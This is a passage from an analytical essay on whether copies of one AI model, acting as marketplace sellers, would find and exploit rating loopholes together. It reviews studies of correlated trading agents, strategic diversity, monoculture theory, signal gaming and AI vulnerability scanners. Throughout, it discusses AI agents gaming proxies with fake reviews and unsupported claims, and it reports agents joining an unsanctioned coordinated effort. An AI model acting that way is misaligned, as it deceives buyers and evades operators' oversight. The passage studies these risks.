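Copies can be faster still if they search separately and share what they find. With N copies, the first discovery takes 1/(Nr) on average. If the finder tells the others at once, they can all exploit the loophole immediately. The table compares this with the other two cases for 100 agents and a rate of 1% per day.

| Share of agents needed | Independent | Perfectly correlated | Separate searches, pooled finds |
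|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 days | 100 days | 1 day |
| 30% | 36 days | 100 days | 1 day |
| 63% | 99 days | 100 days | 1 day |
| 90% | 230 days | 100 days | 1 day |

The gain comes from having a hundred separate chances of success and a channel through which one success reaches every copy. Perfectly correlated copies have nothing to pool, because a hundred of them amount to a single search. Even if messages took a month to arrive, pooling copies would still reach the 30% threshold sooner than independent agents.

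The calculation doesn't depend on the agents being copies. Different models with the same average rate would also make their first discovery after a day, and they would do as well if they shared it and could all use it. Copies are more likely to all be able to use it, since an exploit that suits one copy's abilities suits the others', while a different model might fail to carry it out. Common ownership could matter more than a common model, because one person running a hundred seller accounts has no reason to keep an exploit from any of them. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined a single unsanctioned effort, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated on a shared message board, so the episode is evidence about agents that communicate, not about copies that arrive at the same act separately.

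### Correlated traders in a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how correlated AI agents' behavior is when they don't communicate. They studied trading, where a price should follow an asset's true value, and split each agent's action into two parts. The corrective part pushes the price toward the true value. For example, if the asset is worth $120 and trades at $100, the $20 gap leads the agent to buy. The other part is the agent's response to everything else, such as recent price trends, its portfolio limits or stories about the company.

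If the agents' remainders are independent, they cancel out as the number of agents grows. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's remainder, and ρ the average correlation between the remainders of two agents. The variance of the average remainder of N agents is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as agents join, but the second doesn't depend on N, so adding agents can't reduce the risk below ρσ².

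The same formula describes the share of sellers who exploit a rating. If each seller has a 10% chance of exploiting it, σ² is 0.09. When sellers act independently, the standard deviation of the share falls from 3 percentage points with 100 sellers to 0.3 with 10,000. When the correlation between sellers is 0.2, it falls only from 13.7 points to 13.4. With that correlation, the operator of a large marketplace can't rely on the number of sellers to keep the share of exploiters near its average.

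To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analyst opinions. They averaged five responses per model and scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and correlated what remained for each of the 21 pairs of models. The floor, the variance that remains however many models are combined, was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. On these figures, combining eight models would reduce the variance by less than half, compared with seven eighths if the models were independent.

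More capable pairs of models were more correlated. Ross and colleagues ran regressions to predict a pair's correlation from the models' average capability and whether they came from the same company. The regressions explained 58% of the variation in correlation when capability was measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 48% when it was measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Capability was a strong predictor in both regressions, but sharing a company was not significant in either. They conclude that buying models from more companies doesn't address the main source of correlated failures.

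The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The paper lists eight models for this experiment, two from each of four companies, so whichever seven it used, only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, and an effect of company could easily go unnoticed. The pairs also aren't independent observations, because each model appears in six of them, which makes the link with capability look more certain than it is. Capability may matter partly because weak models give erratic answers that don't correlate with other models' answers. Averaging five responses also removes much of the randomness that would make individual agents in a market differ. Every pair consisted of two different models, so the experiment doesn't measure how correlated copies of one model are.

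Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. A market maker quoted prices, and the traders were either agents built on a single language model or "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. As language models replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely, so acting alike helped the market when the agents shared accurate information. In markets without noise traders, the price's average error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The errors differed because some models traded more strongly than others on the gap between the price and the true value.

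The result reversed when the shared information was misleading. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average error reached five to seven times that of a market of noise traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Adding agents made the error larger, because each new agent made the same mistake.

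This part of the study provides less evidence about uniformity than it may seem to. All the agents read comments telling them to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment's design produced the correlation. No market mixed different language models, so there is no diverse population to compare with. Ross and colleagues' theory predicts that mixing would have helped only partly. They divide the remainder into a component shared by agents of one model family, a component shared by everyone in the same environment, and noise specific to each agent. Mixing families makes the first component differ between agents but leaves the second unchanged. In a marketplace, a widely read post explaining how to game the rating would belong to the second component, and sellers on different models could all act on it.

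The medical billing example in their appendix is closer to gaming a proxy. Hospitals could use AI agents to document treatments in a way that maximizes payment, and insurers could use others to reject claims. Billing is then a proxy for the care patients received. If the hospitals' models have all learned to associate certain diagnostic codes with higher payments, many hospitals will start overusing those codes at the same time, without any contact between them. Ross and colleagues have no data on this case and leave open whether their results extend beyond simulated markets.

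### When it pays to be different

Agents that act alike might stop once doing so hurts them. Sellers often have a reason to differ, since a loophole may lose its value, or attract the operator's attention, as more of them use it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can differ on purpose. They gave 16 models and 301 people twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a color. In one condition, participants only had to give a valid answer. In the second, they would earn a reward if their answer matched that of another participant of the same kind, and in the third, if it differed. The models didn't communicate, and each answered every question fifty times per condition. The table shows how often two answers matched on average.

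| | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models adjusted to the incentives, but copies that should have given different answers still agreed 27% of the time. That would happen, for example, if about half the copies gave the same answer and the rest all gave different ones. If sellers chose loopholes this way, about half of them would choose the same one, even though each would gain from picking another. Two different models agreed much less often, so a marketplace with several models should spread its sellers over more loopholes.

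The models often seemed to understand the task, since their written reasoning in this condition was mostly about choosing obscure answers. But if one copy thinks of an obscure answer, another copy is likely to think of it too. Ballestero and colleagues also show that two identical agents will always fail if they always respond to the same instructions in the same way, because their success rate is one minus their agreement rate. Copies therefore need some source of randomness to give different answers.

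At the highest temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, copies agreed less often, but the drop wasn't statistically significant and people still did better. Giving each copy the profile of a different human participant also helped, but didn't close the gap with people. When Ballestero and colleagues instead asked models to list a hundred valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies matched only 12% of the time. The models had the answers and some ability to randomize, but didn't make full use of them when told only that differing would be rewarded.

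Models also varied widely around these averages. Copies of Gemma3-27B matched 93% of the time when they should have differed, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better than the others, which complicates the finding that more capable models behave more alike. Ross and colleagues measured similarity when nothing rewarded agents for differing, and capable models may behave alike by default yet be better at differing when they have a reason to. The matching figures date from November 2025, so newer models may have improved. Unlike cities, loopholes have to be found before a seller can choose among them. If a rating has only two known loopholes, even people who try to differ will often use the same one.

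Learning by trial and error may not separate copies either. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues study games in which players gain by acting differently, such as two firms that would each do better if only one of them expanded. They prove that agents that start out identical and learn by gradient methods, which adjust a model's parameters in small steps, stay identical and settle on an outcome that is often worse for both. Slight differences in design don't always prevent this. The theorem covers agents that learn while playing each other, so it applies to sellers whose models keep training on their market results, and less directly to copies with fixed parameters.

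### Why sellers would end up with the same model

Sellers may choose the same model even if it makes them worse off as a group. This follows from Kleinberg and Raghavan's result on two firms that each hire using either a private ranking or a shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own ranking instead, it gets its own first choice unless the first firm has already hired that person.

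The theorem requires two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the runner-up on that list. A firm must also benefit from hiring after a less accurate rival, who is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Under the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own ranking if the algorithm is only equally accurate. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between them. At that point, by the second condition, the firm would do better with its own ranking if its rival also used a private one. If the algorithm then improves slightly more, each firm prefers it whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both used private rankings.

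Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for private rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm. A private ranking then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each firm expects a value of 1.241 if both use private rankings and 1.236 if both use the algorithm. If only one firm uses the algorithm, it expects 1.277 and the other expects 1.229. Each firm therefore does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it and expect about half a percent less than if both had used private rankings.

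Kleinberg and Raghavan's result, often cited as a warning about monoculture, implies that monoculture among exploiters can benefit the operator. If the firms are sellers and the candidates are loopholes that pay only the first seller to use them, sellers who share a method find less valuable loopholes than they would with separate methods. If any number of sellers can use the same loophole, as with fake reviews, the second seller loses nothing by making the same choice as the first, and the theorem doesn't apply.

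The incentive to choose the same tool does carry over. Each seller gains by using the best model available, even if the marketplace becomes less varied, so a uniform population can arise without anyone planning it. Ross and colleagues describe the same problem for companies that deploy AI agents.

Later work suggests that the loss from such choices is limited. Hedden and Raghavan describe a later model in which firms choose among several shared and independent rankings. The best possible total in that model is at most twice what the firms achieve by choosing for themselves, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a tight bound for a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Both results are about the quality of hires, so they don't set a limit on how much harm sellers who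 all choose the same model could do to a rating.

### The reply to critics of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan think critics of monoculture exaggerate its dangers. The best-known objection is that if every firm uses one algorithm, the people it rejects will be shut out everywhere. They answer that the number of jobs is the same either way. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate stays unemployed, whether or not the firms share a ranking. A candidate rejected by the first firm may still be hired by the second, because the first firm's favorite is no longer available.

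This answer depends on each candidate being able to take only one job. Hedden and Raghavan give film awards as a case where it fails, since every jury can honor the same actor. Most loopholes are more like awards than jobs. One seller buying fake reviews doesn't stop the other ninety-nine from doing the same, so nothing forces copies to use different loopholes. The defense of monoculture in hiring is therefore little reason for the operator of a rating to worry less about copies.

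Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to weaken monoculture. If all its rivals rely on the same algorithm, a firm can profit from information that the algorithm lacks. Sellers would have a similar incentive to look for loopholes that others overlook, especially once the operator starts to police the popular ones. It is doubtful that copies would act on this incentive, given how often Ballestero and colleagues' models agreed when they had reason not to. The sellers' owners could still do so by switching models or giving their agents different tools.

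Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it explores too little. In their model, people choose in turn between two options whose average payoffs are unknown, always picking the one with the better record so far. Under monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results, while under polyculture, people are split into groups and see only their own group's results. If the better option starts with a run of bad luck, everyone may abandon it for good under monoculture, but under polyculture some groups will probably keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough time, monoculture is more likely than polyculture to fail to identify the better option.

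Pooling has a drawback for exploiters, since copies that share every result may give up on a good loophole that failed a few times at first. Separate groups of sellers would probably reach mass use later but learn more about which loopholes are profitable. Pooling doesn't always reduce exploration, though. In a simulation of repeated hiring, one shared algorithm that started with all the information of the separate ones made better choices than they did and learned roughly as much about the candidates.

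Hedden and Raghavan add that people in a monoculture can explore enough if some of them ignore the shared advice, have different preferences or like to take risks. Copies of a language model that sample their outputs will sometimes try an option with a poor record, which may be enough for the group to return to the better loophole.

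## The case that uniform gaming can leave a ranking intact

Suppose every seller in a marketplace buys enough fake reviews to raise its rating by the same amount. All the ratings are now wrong, but the best seller still has the highest one, and a buyer who picks the top-rated seller gets the same one as before. On this third view, a proxy loses information because agents game it unequally. A uniform population might then do less harm than a diverse one, even if all its members exploit the rating.

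### Equal and unequal bonuses

Write a seller's score as quality plus a gaming bonus:

S = Q + B

If B is the same for everyone, the order of the sellers doesn't change. If B varies between sellers independently of quality, the correlation between score and quality is

Corr(S, Q) = √( Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(B)) )

The average size of the bonus doesn't appear in the formula, so a bonus of 100 for every seller doesn't damage the ranking, but a bonus of 2 for only some sellers does.

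Suppose sellers' quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and an exploit adds 2 to a seller's score. If a share p of sellers uses it, regardless of quality, the variance of the bonus is 4p(1 − p).

| Share of sellers gaming | Correlation of score and quality | Pairs of sellers in the wrong order | Average quality of the top-rated tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.75 |
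| 10% | 0.86 | 8% | 1.21 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 13% | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 21% | 1.43 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 8% | 1.71 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.75 |

The rating works worst when only some sellers game it, though the worst share depends on how buyers use the rating. The correlation is lowest when half the sellers game. Buyers who look only at the top tenth of the list do worst when a little under a fifth of sellers game. Even when only 10% of sellers game, they hold about 61% of the places in the top tenth. At 50%, they hold nearly all of those places, but so many compete for them that only the better gamers get in.

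The correlation also depends on who games. It is 0.71 if the half that games is chosen at random, 0.32 if it is the worse half, and 0.95 if it is the better half. A rating can therefore stay informative under unequal gaming when good sellers do most of it, but there is little reason to expect good sellers to post most fake reviews.

### Why two models can be worse than one

Suppose half the sellers run on a model that finds the exploit and half on a model that never does. The correlation is 0.71. If all of them ran on either model, it would be 1, because either everyone would have the bonus or no one would. The damage to the ranking depends on the gap between the models' bonuses. If one model's exploit adds 2 and the other's adds 1.5, the correlation is 0.97, so two models that game about equally well leave the ranking nearly intact. In Tang and colleagues' tool markets, Gemini sellers made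 far more unsupported claims than the rest, so adding them would probably disturb the ranking more than any mixture of the other four models.

A uniform population doesn't automatically keep the ranking intact, because the argument requires equal bonuses and identical agents only have equal chances of finding a loophole. If identical sellers search independently and each has a 1% chance per day of finding it, the share of sellers gaming the proxy takes about seven months to rise from 10% to 90%, and the correlation stays below 0.86 throughout. Copies that act at the same moment, or immediately share what they find, skip almost all of this period. Acting together can therefore speed up mass use of a loophole, but here it also preserves the ranking.

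The ranking may still be imperfect when every agent is gaming, because some copies will write more convincing fake reviews than others. If the bonus from fake reviews averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation recovers to 0.89 once everyone is gaming, and stays there.

### Sellers who choose how much to game

The examples so far give each seller a bonus, but real sellers choose how much effort to make, and better sellers might reasonably choose to make less. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) prove in *Strategic Ranking* that the ranking still survives under certain conditions. In their model, applicants compete for a fixed number of places, as in college admissions, and an applicant's chance of a place depends only on rank. An applicant's score is a skill term multiplied by an effort term, and a given amount of effort is equally hard for everyone. In every equilibrium, where no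 applicant would gain by changing their effort, applicants have the same chance of a place as they would if nobody made any effort.

The proof relies on all applicants having the same cost of effort. More skilled applicants score higher for the same effort, so they need less effort to reach any given score. If reaching a certain score is worthwhile for one applicant, reaching at least that score is worthwhile for everyone more skilled, so a weaker rival can't overtake anyone in a way that changes the rewards. The order therefore holds even if sellers game by different amounts, as long as they have the same skill at gaming and the same costs. Sellers who all rent the same model at the same price are roughly in this position.

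Liu and colleagues also study competition between groups with unequal access to resources. In that setting, rewards that raise the school's benefit also widen the welfare gap between the groups and reduce the disadvantaged group's chance of admission. In a marketplace, the advantaged group would be sellers who can afford a stronger model.

### Muddled information

The best-known theory of unequal gaming comes from two economists, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*. Their agents differ in two ways that observers can't see. An agent's natural action, η, is what it would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, such as the rating a seller would earn from genuine buyers. Its gaming ability, γ, determines how cheaply it can push its action above that level. Observers see only the action, x, and use it to estimate η. In the leading example that Frankel and Kartik give, the agent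 chooses x to maximize

s · η̂(x) − (x − η)² / γ

Here η̂(x) is the observers' estimate and s is the stakes, meaning how much the agent gains from a higher estimate. The observers understand the agents' incentives, and in equilibrium they draw the best inference they can from the agents' actions.

The main result is that higher stakes make the action less informative about η and more informative about γ. It holds for a general class of payoffs and costs, including the formula above. This loss of information about η doesn't arise in the standard signaling model, where agents differ in one characteristic and better agents find it easier to raise their action further. Each type can then choose a different action, so observers can infer the type from the action. With two characteristics and one action they can't, because a high rating may come from a good seller or from a mediocre one who is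 good at gaming.

In the simplest version, the observers' estimate rises by β for each extra point of x. The agent then does best to choose

x = η + ½sβγ

The last term is the gaming bonus. If η and γ are uncorrelated, the square-root formula applies with a bonus variance of (½sβ)² · Var(γ). Suppose η and γ both have a variance of 1. At stakes of 2, observers settle on a β of 0.68, and the correlation between action and natural action is 0.83. At stakes of 20, β falls to 0.2 and the correlation to 0.45. The observers' growing distrust limits the fall in correlation, since agents gain less from gaming a rating that moves opinions less. If observers had kept taking the rating at face value, with a β of 1, the correlation at stakes of 20 would have been 0.10.

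If all agents have the same gaming ability, the variance of the bonus is zero and x reveals η exactly, whatever the stakes. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), a follow-up by the same economists, attributes the information loss in its model to some website owners doing more search engine optimization than others. If they all responded alike, no information would be lost.

*Muddled Information* also describes how showing agents' actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the observers who already saw them. For example, if lenders began using a marketplace's ratings to decide which sellers to finance, sellers would have more at stake in their ratings, and the ratings could become less useful to buyers.

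### Later work on the theory

The follow-up is about how someone who relies on a gamed measure should use it. This designer, who might be a search engine ranking sites or a platform deciding which sellers to favor, commits in advance to how strongly its decisions will respond to the data. With a variance of 1 for both characteristics and the lower stakes above, a designer who took the score at face value would do no better than one who ignored it. A designer who kept adjusting the weight to the latest data would settle at 0.68, with an average squared error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Giving the score less weight than the data seem to justify discourages some gaming, and the gain in information outweighs the loss from underusing the score. Frankel and Kartik point out that this takes market power, because a lender that underuses credit scores while its competitors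 don't will lose business to them.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) extends the theory to scores built from several features, which an agent may be more or less able to game. A credit score, for example, includes the share of available credit that a consumer uses. The consumer can lower that share by spreading the same spending over more cards, without becoming less likely to default. Frankel and Kartik suggest that such scores should lean toward features that are harder to manipulate, such as the length of credit history.

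Evidence from Brazil complicates the theory. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied the ENEM, a national exam the government created to measure the performance of high schools. Some federal universities began using it for admissions in 2009 and others five or more years later, so similar students took the same exam with low stakes in some states and high stakes in others. When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public school students widened by about 10%, as one would expect if richer families bought more test preparation.

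But the scores became more informative. Their correlation with whether students stayed in college and graduated rose by 10–30%, depending on the outcome, and it also rose among students in the same programs. Reyes and colleagues found that private school students improved most on skills that were relatively good predictors of college outcomes, so the students seem to have learned something useful from the preparation. The earnings data came too early in the students' careers to show whether scores also became better predictors of pay.

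This doesn't contradict *Muddled Information*, which predicts only that the signal will become less informative about the natural action. Universities care about how students will do, and gaming ability may contribute to that. In a version of the follow-up's model with uncorrelated characteristics and the same manipulability as in the example above, a designer who puts more than about 38% of the weight on gaming ability should respond more strongly to the score than the data suggest. Fake reviews are different from test preparation, because a talent for producing them is worth nothing to buyers. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that sellers who buy them also cut corners on their products. Such a negative correlation can do more harm than random gaming, and with strong enough incentives a higher rating may indicate a worse seller.

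### Ranks, pass marks and caps

When all sellers game equally, their ranking stays the same, but a fixed cutoff becomes less informative. In the earlier example, where quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, suppose a marketplace certifies every seller with a score of at least 1. Without gaming, 16% of sellers pass, with an average quality of 1.53. If everyone gains a bonus of 2, 84% pass, and their average quality is 0.29. The ranking is still perfect, but the certificate is now only weak evidence of high quality. If the marketplace certified the top 16% instead, it would choose the same sellers as it would without gaming.

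An operator who knows the size of the bonus can offset it by raising the pass mark by 2. Frankel and Kartik's observers do something like this, since they know how much gaming to expect and subtract the average amount from every action. This correction is harder when the agents are copies of one model. If there is a 10% chance that all of them find the exploit and a 90% chance that none does, no pass mark set in advance is right in both cases. A mark of 3 would be right if they find it, but would pass only about one seller in 700 if they don't. A ranking works in both cases, so the operator doesn't need to know which has occurred.

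Research on AI benchmarks offers some support for trusting ranks more than scores. Researchers have compared image-recognition models for years on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, so the models might have become fitted to that particular test. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that when researchers tested the models on new images, their order stayed remarkably consistent. The order on the public leaderboards of Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, was also a good guide to the order on data the contestants hadn't seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise notes that ImageNet scores don't transfer reliably to other image-classification tests, but models that rank higher on ImageNet also tend to do better on the others. These results don't prove that equal gaming preserved the ranking. The order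 may have held because the models were hardly overfitted, and most of their builders weren't trying to cheat.

Equal bonuses can also destroy a ranking if the score has a ceiling. Suppose five sellers deserve ratings of 3.2, 3.8, 4.1, 4.4 and 4.9 on a five-star scale, and each gains one star from fake reviews. The first two rise to 4.2 and 4.8, but the other three all reach five stars, so buyers can no longer tell the best seller from the third best. With a bonus of two stars, all five are tied. Frankel and Kartik mention this problem, which they call "pooling at the top", for tests with a maximum score. The marketplace could add more stars to the scale, but sellers that are copies of one model will all reach the new maximum too if they can.

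Proxies can also converge without a formal ceiling, as the tool descriptions did when the sellers in Tang and colleagues' study copied one another's wording. This gaming replaced the information in the descriptions, whereas the formula only adds a bonus to it. So the third view applies best to numerical proxies with room to rise, and less well to text, badges or star ratings already near the maximum.

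Gaming can do harm even when it leaves the ranking intact. In Liu and colleagues' model, the number of places is fixed, so the effort applicants put into raising their scores leaves them worse off as a group. The school benefits from the higher scores, whereas a marketplace gains nothing from fake reviews. Liu and colleagues find that adding some randomness to admissions reduces the pressure on applicants but makes the school worse off. A marketplace could similarly show buyers a random selection of well-rated sellers, which would make a slightly higher rating less valuable.

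Gaming may also lead sellers to neglect their work. If each of them moves the same amount of time from serving buyers to collecting fake reviews, and quality drops by half a point across the market, the best seller still has the highest rating. The correlation between score and quality is still 1, but every buyer gets worse service than before, and comparing the sellers will not reveal the decline.

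## How much human and AI searchers overlap

A second searcher adds more coverage when they find different things from the first. The first two views therefore depend on how often different searchers find the same things, which researchers have measured for software flaws.

Two copies of the same model form a uniform population, but their overlap can be low or high, so a raw overlap figure can mislead. If each copy has a 10% chance of finding each loophole, the second finds, on average, only 10% of what the first found. If each has a 90% chance of finding each loophole in one half of the set and a 10% chance for each in the other half, that average rises to 82%. To tell whether searchers A and B differ, one has to compare the overlap between them with the overlap between two runs of A and between two runs of B.

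The miss-probability model makes the comparison exact. If p is A's chance of finding a given loophole and q is B's, then

½(E[p²] + E[q²]) − E[pq] = ½ E[(p − q)²]

Here E[p²] is the share of loopholes that two separate runs of A both find, and E[pq] is the share that one run of A and one run of B both find. The right-hand side is half of Littlewood and colleagues' measure of diversity. Suppose two runs of A have 80 finds in common, and so do two runs of B. If a run of A and a run of B also have 80 in common, A and B are effectively the same searcher. If they have only 50 in common, mixing A and B helps. The test requires running the same searcher twice from scratch, which is easy with a model but nearly impossible with a person, who remembers the first attempt.

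### People who hunt for software flaws

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its software. In a 2017 study of these programs, Maillart and co-authors concluded that a new researcher adds more than further effort by one already taking part. The two would add the same amount if the population were uniform and all searches were independent, so the result suggests that the researchers differ, that their searches are not all independent, or both.

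A newcomer may succeed because of a fresh start rather than different skills. People tend to go back to methods that worked for them before, so someone's tenth search resembles their first, and even a newcomer with the same background would start fresh. Veterans may also try less hard once the easy rewards are gone. This matters for AI agents because a new copy of a model with no memory of earlier attempts also starts fresh, so it may be more like a new researcher than a tired veteran.

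*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimates how often someone finds a flaw that another person already knows about. The revised version of October 2017 gives a rate of 12.7% over the whole dataset, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser in 2009–2017 to 21.9% for the Android phone system in 2016–2017. The first version, published in July, gave 15–20% within a year for flaws in Android, Chrome and Firefox from 2014 to 2016, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Estimates made before the paper were between 1% and 9%.

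Ablon and Bogart, at the RAND Corporation, got much lower figures from a private collection of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) defines the collision rate as the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose within a given period. CyberScoop gives the rate as 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years, the longest interval the data allowed. Ablon told Threatpost (*Zero Days Have Staying Power*) that the low rates surprised the researchers.

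If the first year's rate had held for 14 years, others would have found 56% of the flaws, but they found 40%. This gap would be expected if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Some of it could also be because the collection covers 2002 to 2016, so flaws added late had less time to be found.

The two datasets differ in ways that would push RAND's rate down. RAND's collision rate leaves out anyone who found the same flaw and also kept it secret. Its flaws were ones that skilled people had chosen to target and keep, which are probably harder to find than the average entry in a bug tracker. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls RAND's dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic, and notes that it addresses a slightly different question from the one that mainly worries critics of government secrecy.

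Both rates depend on how many other people are looking, which nobody knows, so neither measures the overlap between two people. If a hundred other people had each been equally likely to find a flaw, a rate of 12.7% would mean that each had about a 0.14% chance of finding it. With a thousand, the chance would be about 0.014%. Any two bug hunters therefore overlap very little on a typical flaw, but people in a uniform population who rarely succeed would overlap just as little.

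The RAND slides in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, 2017), a joint presentation by the two teams, give two possible reasons for a low collision rate. Flaws may be so dense that two people seldom find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. Different skills among searchers would be a third reason, and the rates alone can't distinguish it from the other two.

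In Herr and colleagues' data, over 60% of rediscoveries of Chrome and Android flaws came in the first month after the original disclosure. Repairs probably explain part of this, because nobody can rediscover a flaw once it is fixed. But the same pattern would appear if a new release, tool or technique led many people to search the same code at once. In that case, people with different skills would act alike for a while, just as sellers running on different models might all act on one widely read post.

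### Twenty-four AI scanners on one codebase

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI searchers. Galea Curmi and Wilde scanned about 150 files of Conduit, their pseudonym for a production program that passes requests to language-model providers. Conduit's code is public, but its flaws hadn't been published when they scanned it, so the models couldn't recall reports of them.

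The researchers scanned twice with each of 24 configurations, each consisting of a model and the software that runs it. In each scan, a simple filter picked suspicious files, and the model investigated them and reported flaws. In a separate session, the same model then checked its own reports and discarded those it no longer judged correct. The remaining reports were matched so that two descriptions of the same mistake counted once, then reviewed by a model from another family. The last step was a working demonstration of the flaw.

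The 48 scans found 265 confirmed security flaws, counted by root cause. The best configuration, built on Z.AI's GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60%) in its two scans. Thirty-eight flaws (14%) were each found by only one model. Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that models complement each other and that full coverage requires a combination of them.

Some of the apparent difference between models is variation between runs. The table shows how many security flaws five of the configurations found. Overlap is the number of flaws found in both scans divided by the number found in at least one.

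| Model | First scan | Second scan | Both | Either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 160 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 130 | 0.62 |
| Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 105 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 | 10 | 6 | 17 | 0.35 |

Across all 24 configurations, one scan found about 70 flaws on average, and a second scan by the same configuration raised the total by about a third. So a second copy of a model, searching separately, finds many flaws the first missed. Gemma, a small model, is the exception. Its two scans agreed almost completely, but only because both found the same 19 to 23 flaws and missed over 90% of the list.

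Changing the model seems to add more. The other 23 configurations found 105 flaws that GLM-5.3 had missed. But they made 46 scans in total while GLM-5.3 made two, and nobody ran GLM-5.3 another 46 times for comparison. Its two scans are consistent with two quite different accounts of its abilities.

Two scans by GLM-5.3 find about 121 flaws each, with 82 in common, and two accounts fit those figures. In the first, the model has the same chance of finding every flaw within its reach and no chance of finding the rest. That chance would be 68% and its reach about 178 flaws, so further scans would soon find all 178, and the other 87 would need a different model. In the second, its chance varies smoothly from flaw to flaw, following a beta distribution with many flaws near 0, many near 1 and some in between. Under this account, 48 scans by GLM-5.3 alone would find about 250 of the 265 flaws, and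 using other models would gain almost nothing. Ten scans would be enough to tell the accounts apart, since they would find about 178 flaws under the first and about 220 under the second.

The 38 flaws that only one model found don't settle it either. Suppose a flaw is so hard to find that each scan by any model has a 1% chance of finding it. If 24 identical models each scan twice, there is a 38% chance that at least one of them finds it. In 79% of those cases, only one model does, purely by luck. Some of the 38 are surely lucky finds like this.

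A direct test of how differently two models search, such as GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, would be to count the flaws that one scan by each has in common. Two scans by GLM-5.3 share 82 flaws, and two by Luna share 81. If one scan by each model also shared about 81 or 82, the models would be the same searcher for this purpose. The fewer they shared, the more diverse they would be. Galea Curmi and Wilde report the overlap between a model's own two scans but not between models, so their data suggest diversity without measuring it.

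There is better evidence that models really differ in the kinds of flaws they report, since the mix varied from one model to the next. The mix also varied with what a model was told. Models given a map of which functions call which reported fewer secrets leaking into log files and more cases in which an attacker could make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf, even where the total number of flaws stayed flat. GLM-5.1 found 30.5 flaws per scan with a short generic prompt and 71.5 with a long one that listed types of vulnerability and explained how to avoid false alarms, while GPT-5.5 went only from 80 to 86.5. Instructions and information can therefore greatly change a searcher's chances of finding a flaw, and for weaker models perhaps more than the choice of model does.

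This also makes it hard to attribute the differences among the 24 configurations to the models alone. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran in their own companies' coding software, while most of the others ran in a minimal open-source tool. Settings also sometimes changed between a model's two scans. Opus 4.8 found 35 flaws in its first scan and 64 in its second, after a change in its reasoning setting. Changed settings therefore explain some of the variety that seems to come from rerunning a model, and differences in software explain some of what seems to come from changing models.

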